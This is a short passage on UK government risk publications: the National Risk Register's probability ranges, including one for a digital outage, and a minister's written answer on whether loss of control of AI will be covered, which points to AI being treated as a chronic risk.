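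The British government does publish probabilities for some dangers. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) assesses the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register puts the likelihood of a digital outage anywhere from 1 percent to more than 25 percent, an even wider range than the philosopher's. Asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next edition would include loss of control of AI, Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government keeps all the risks under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. The government covers chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which describes 26 medium-term and long-term risks.
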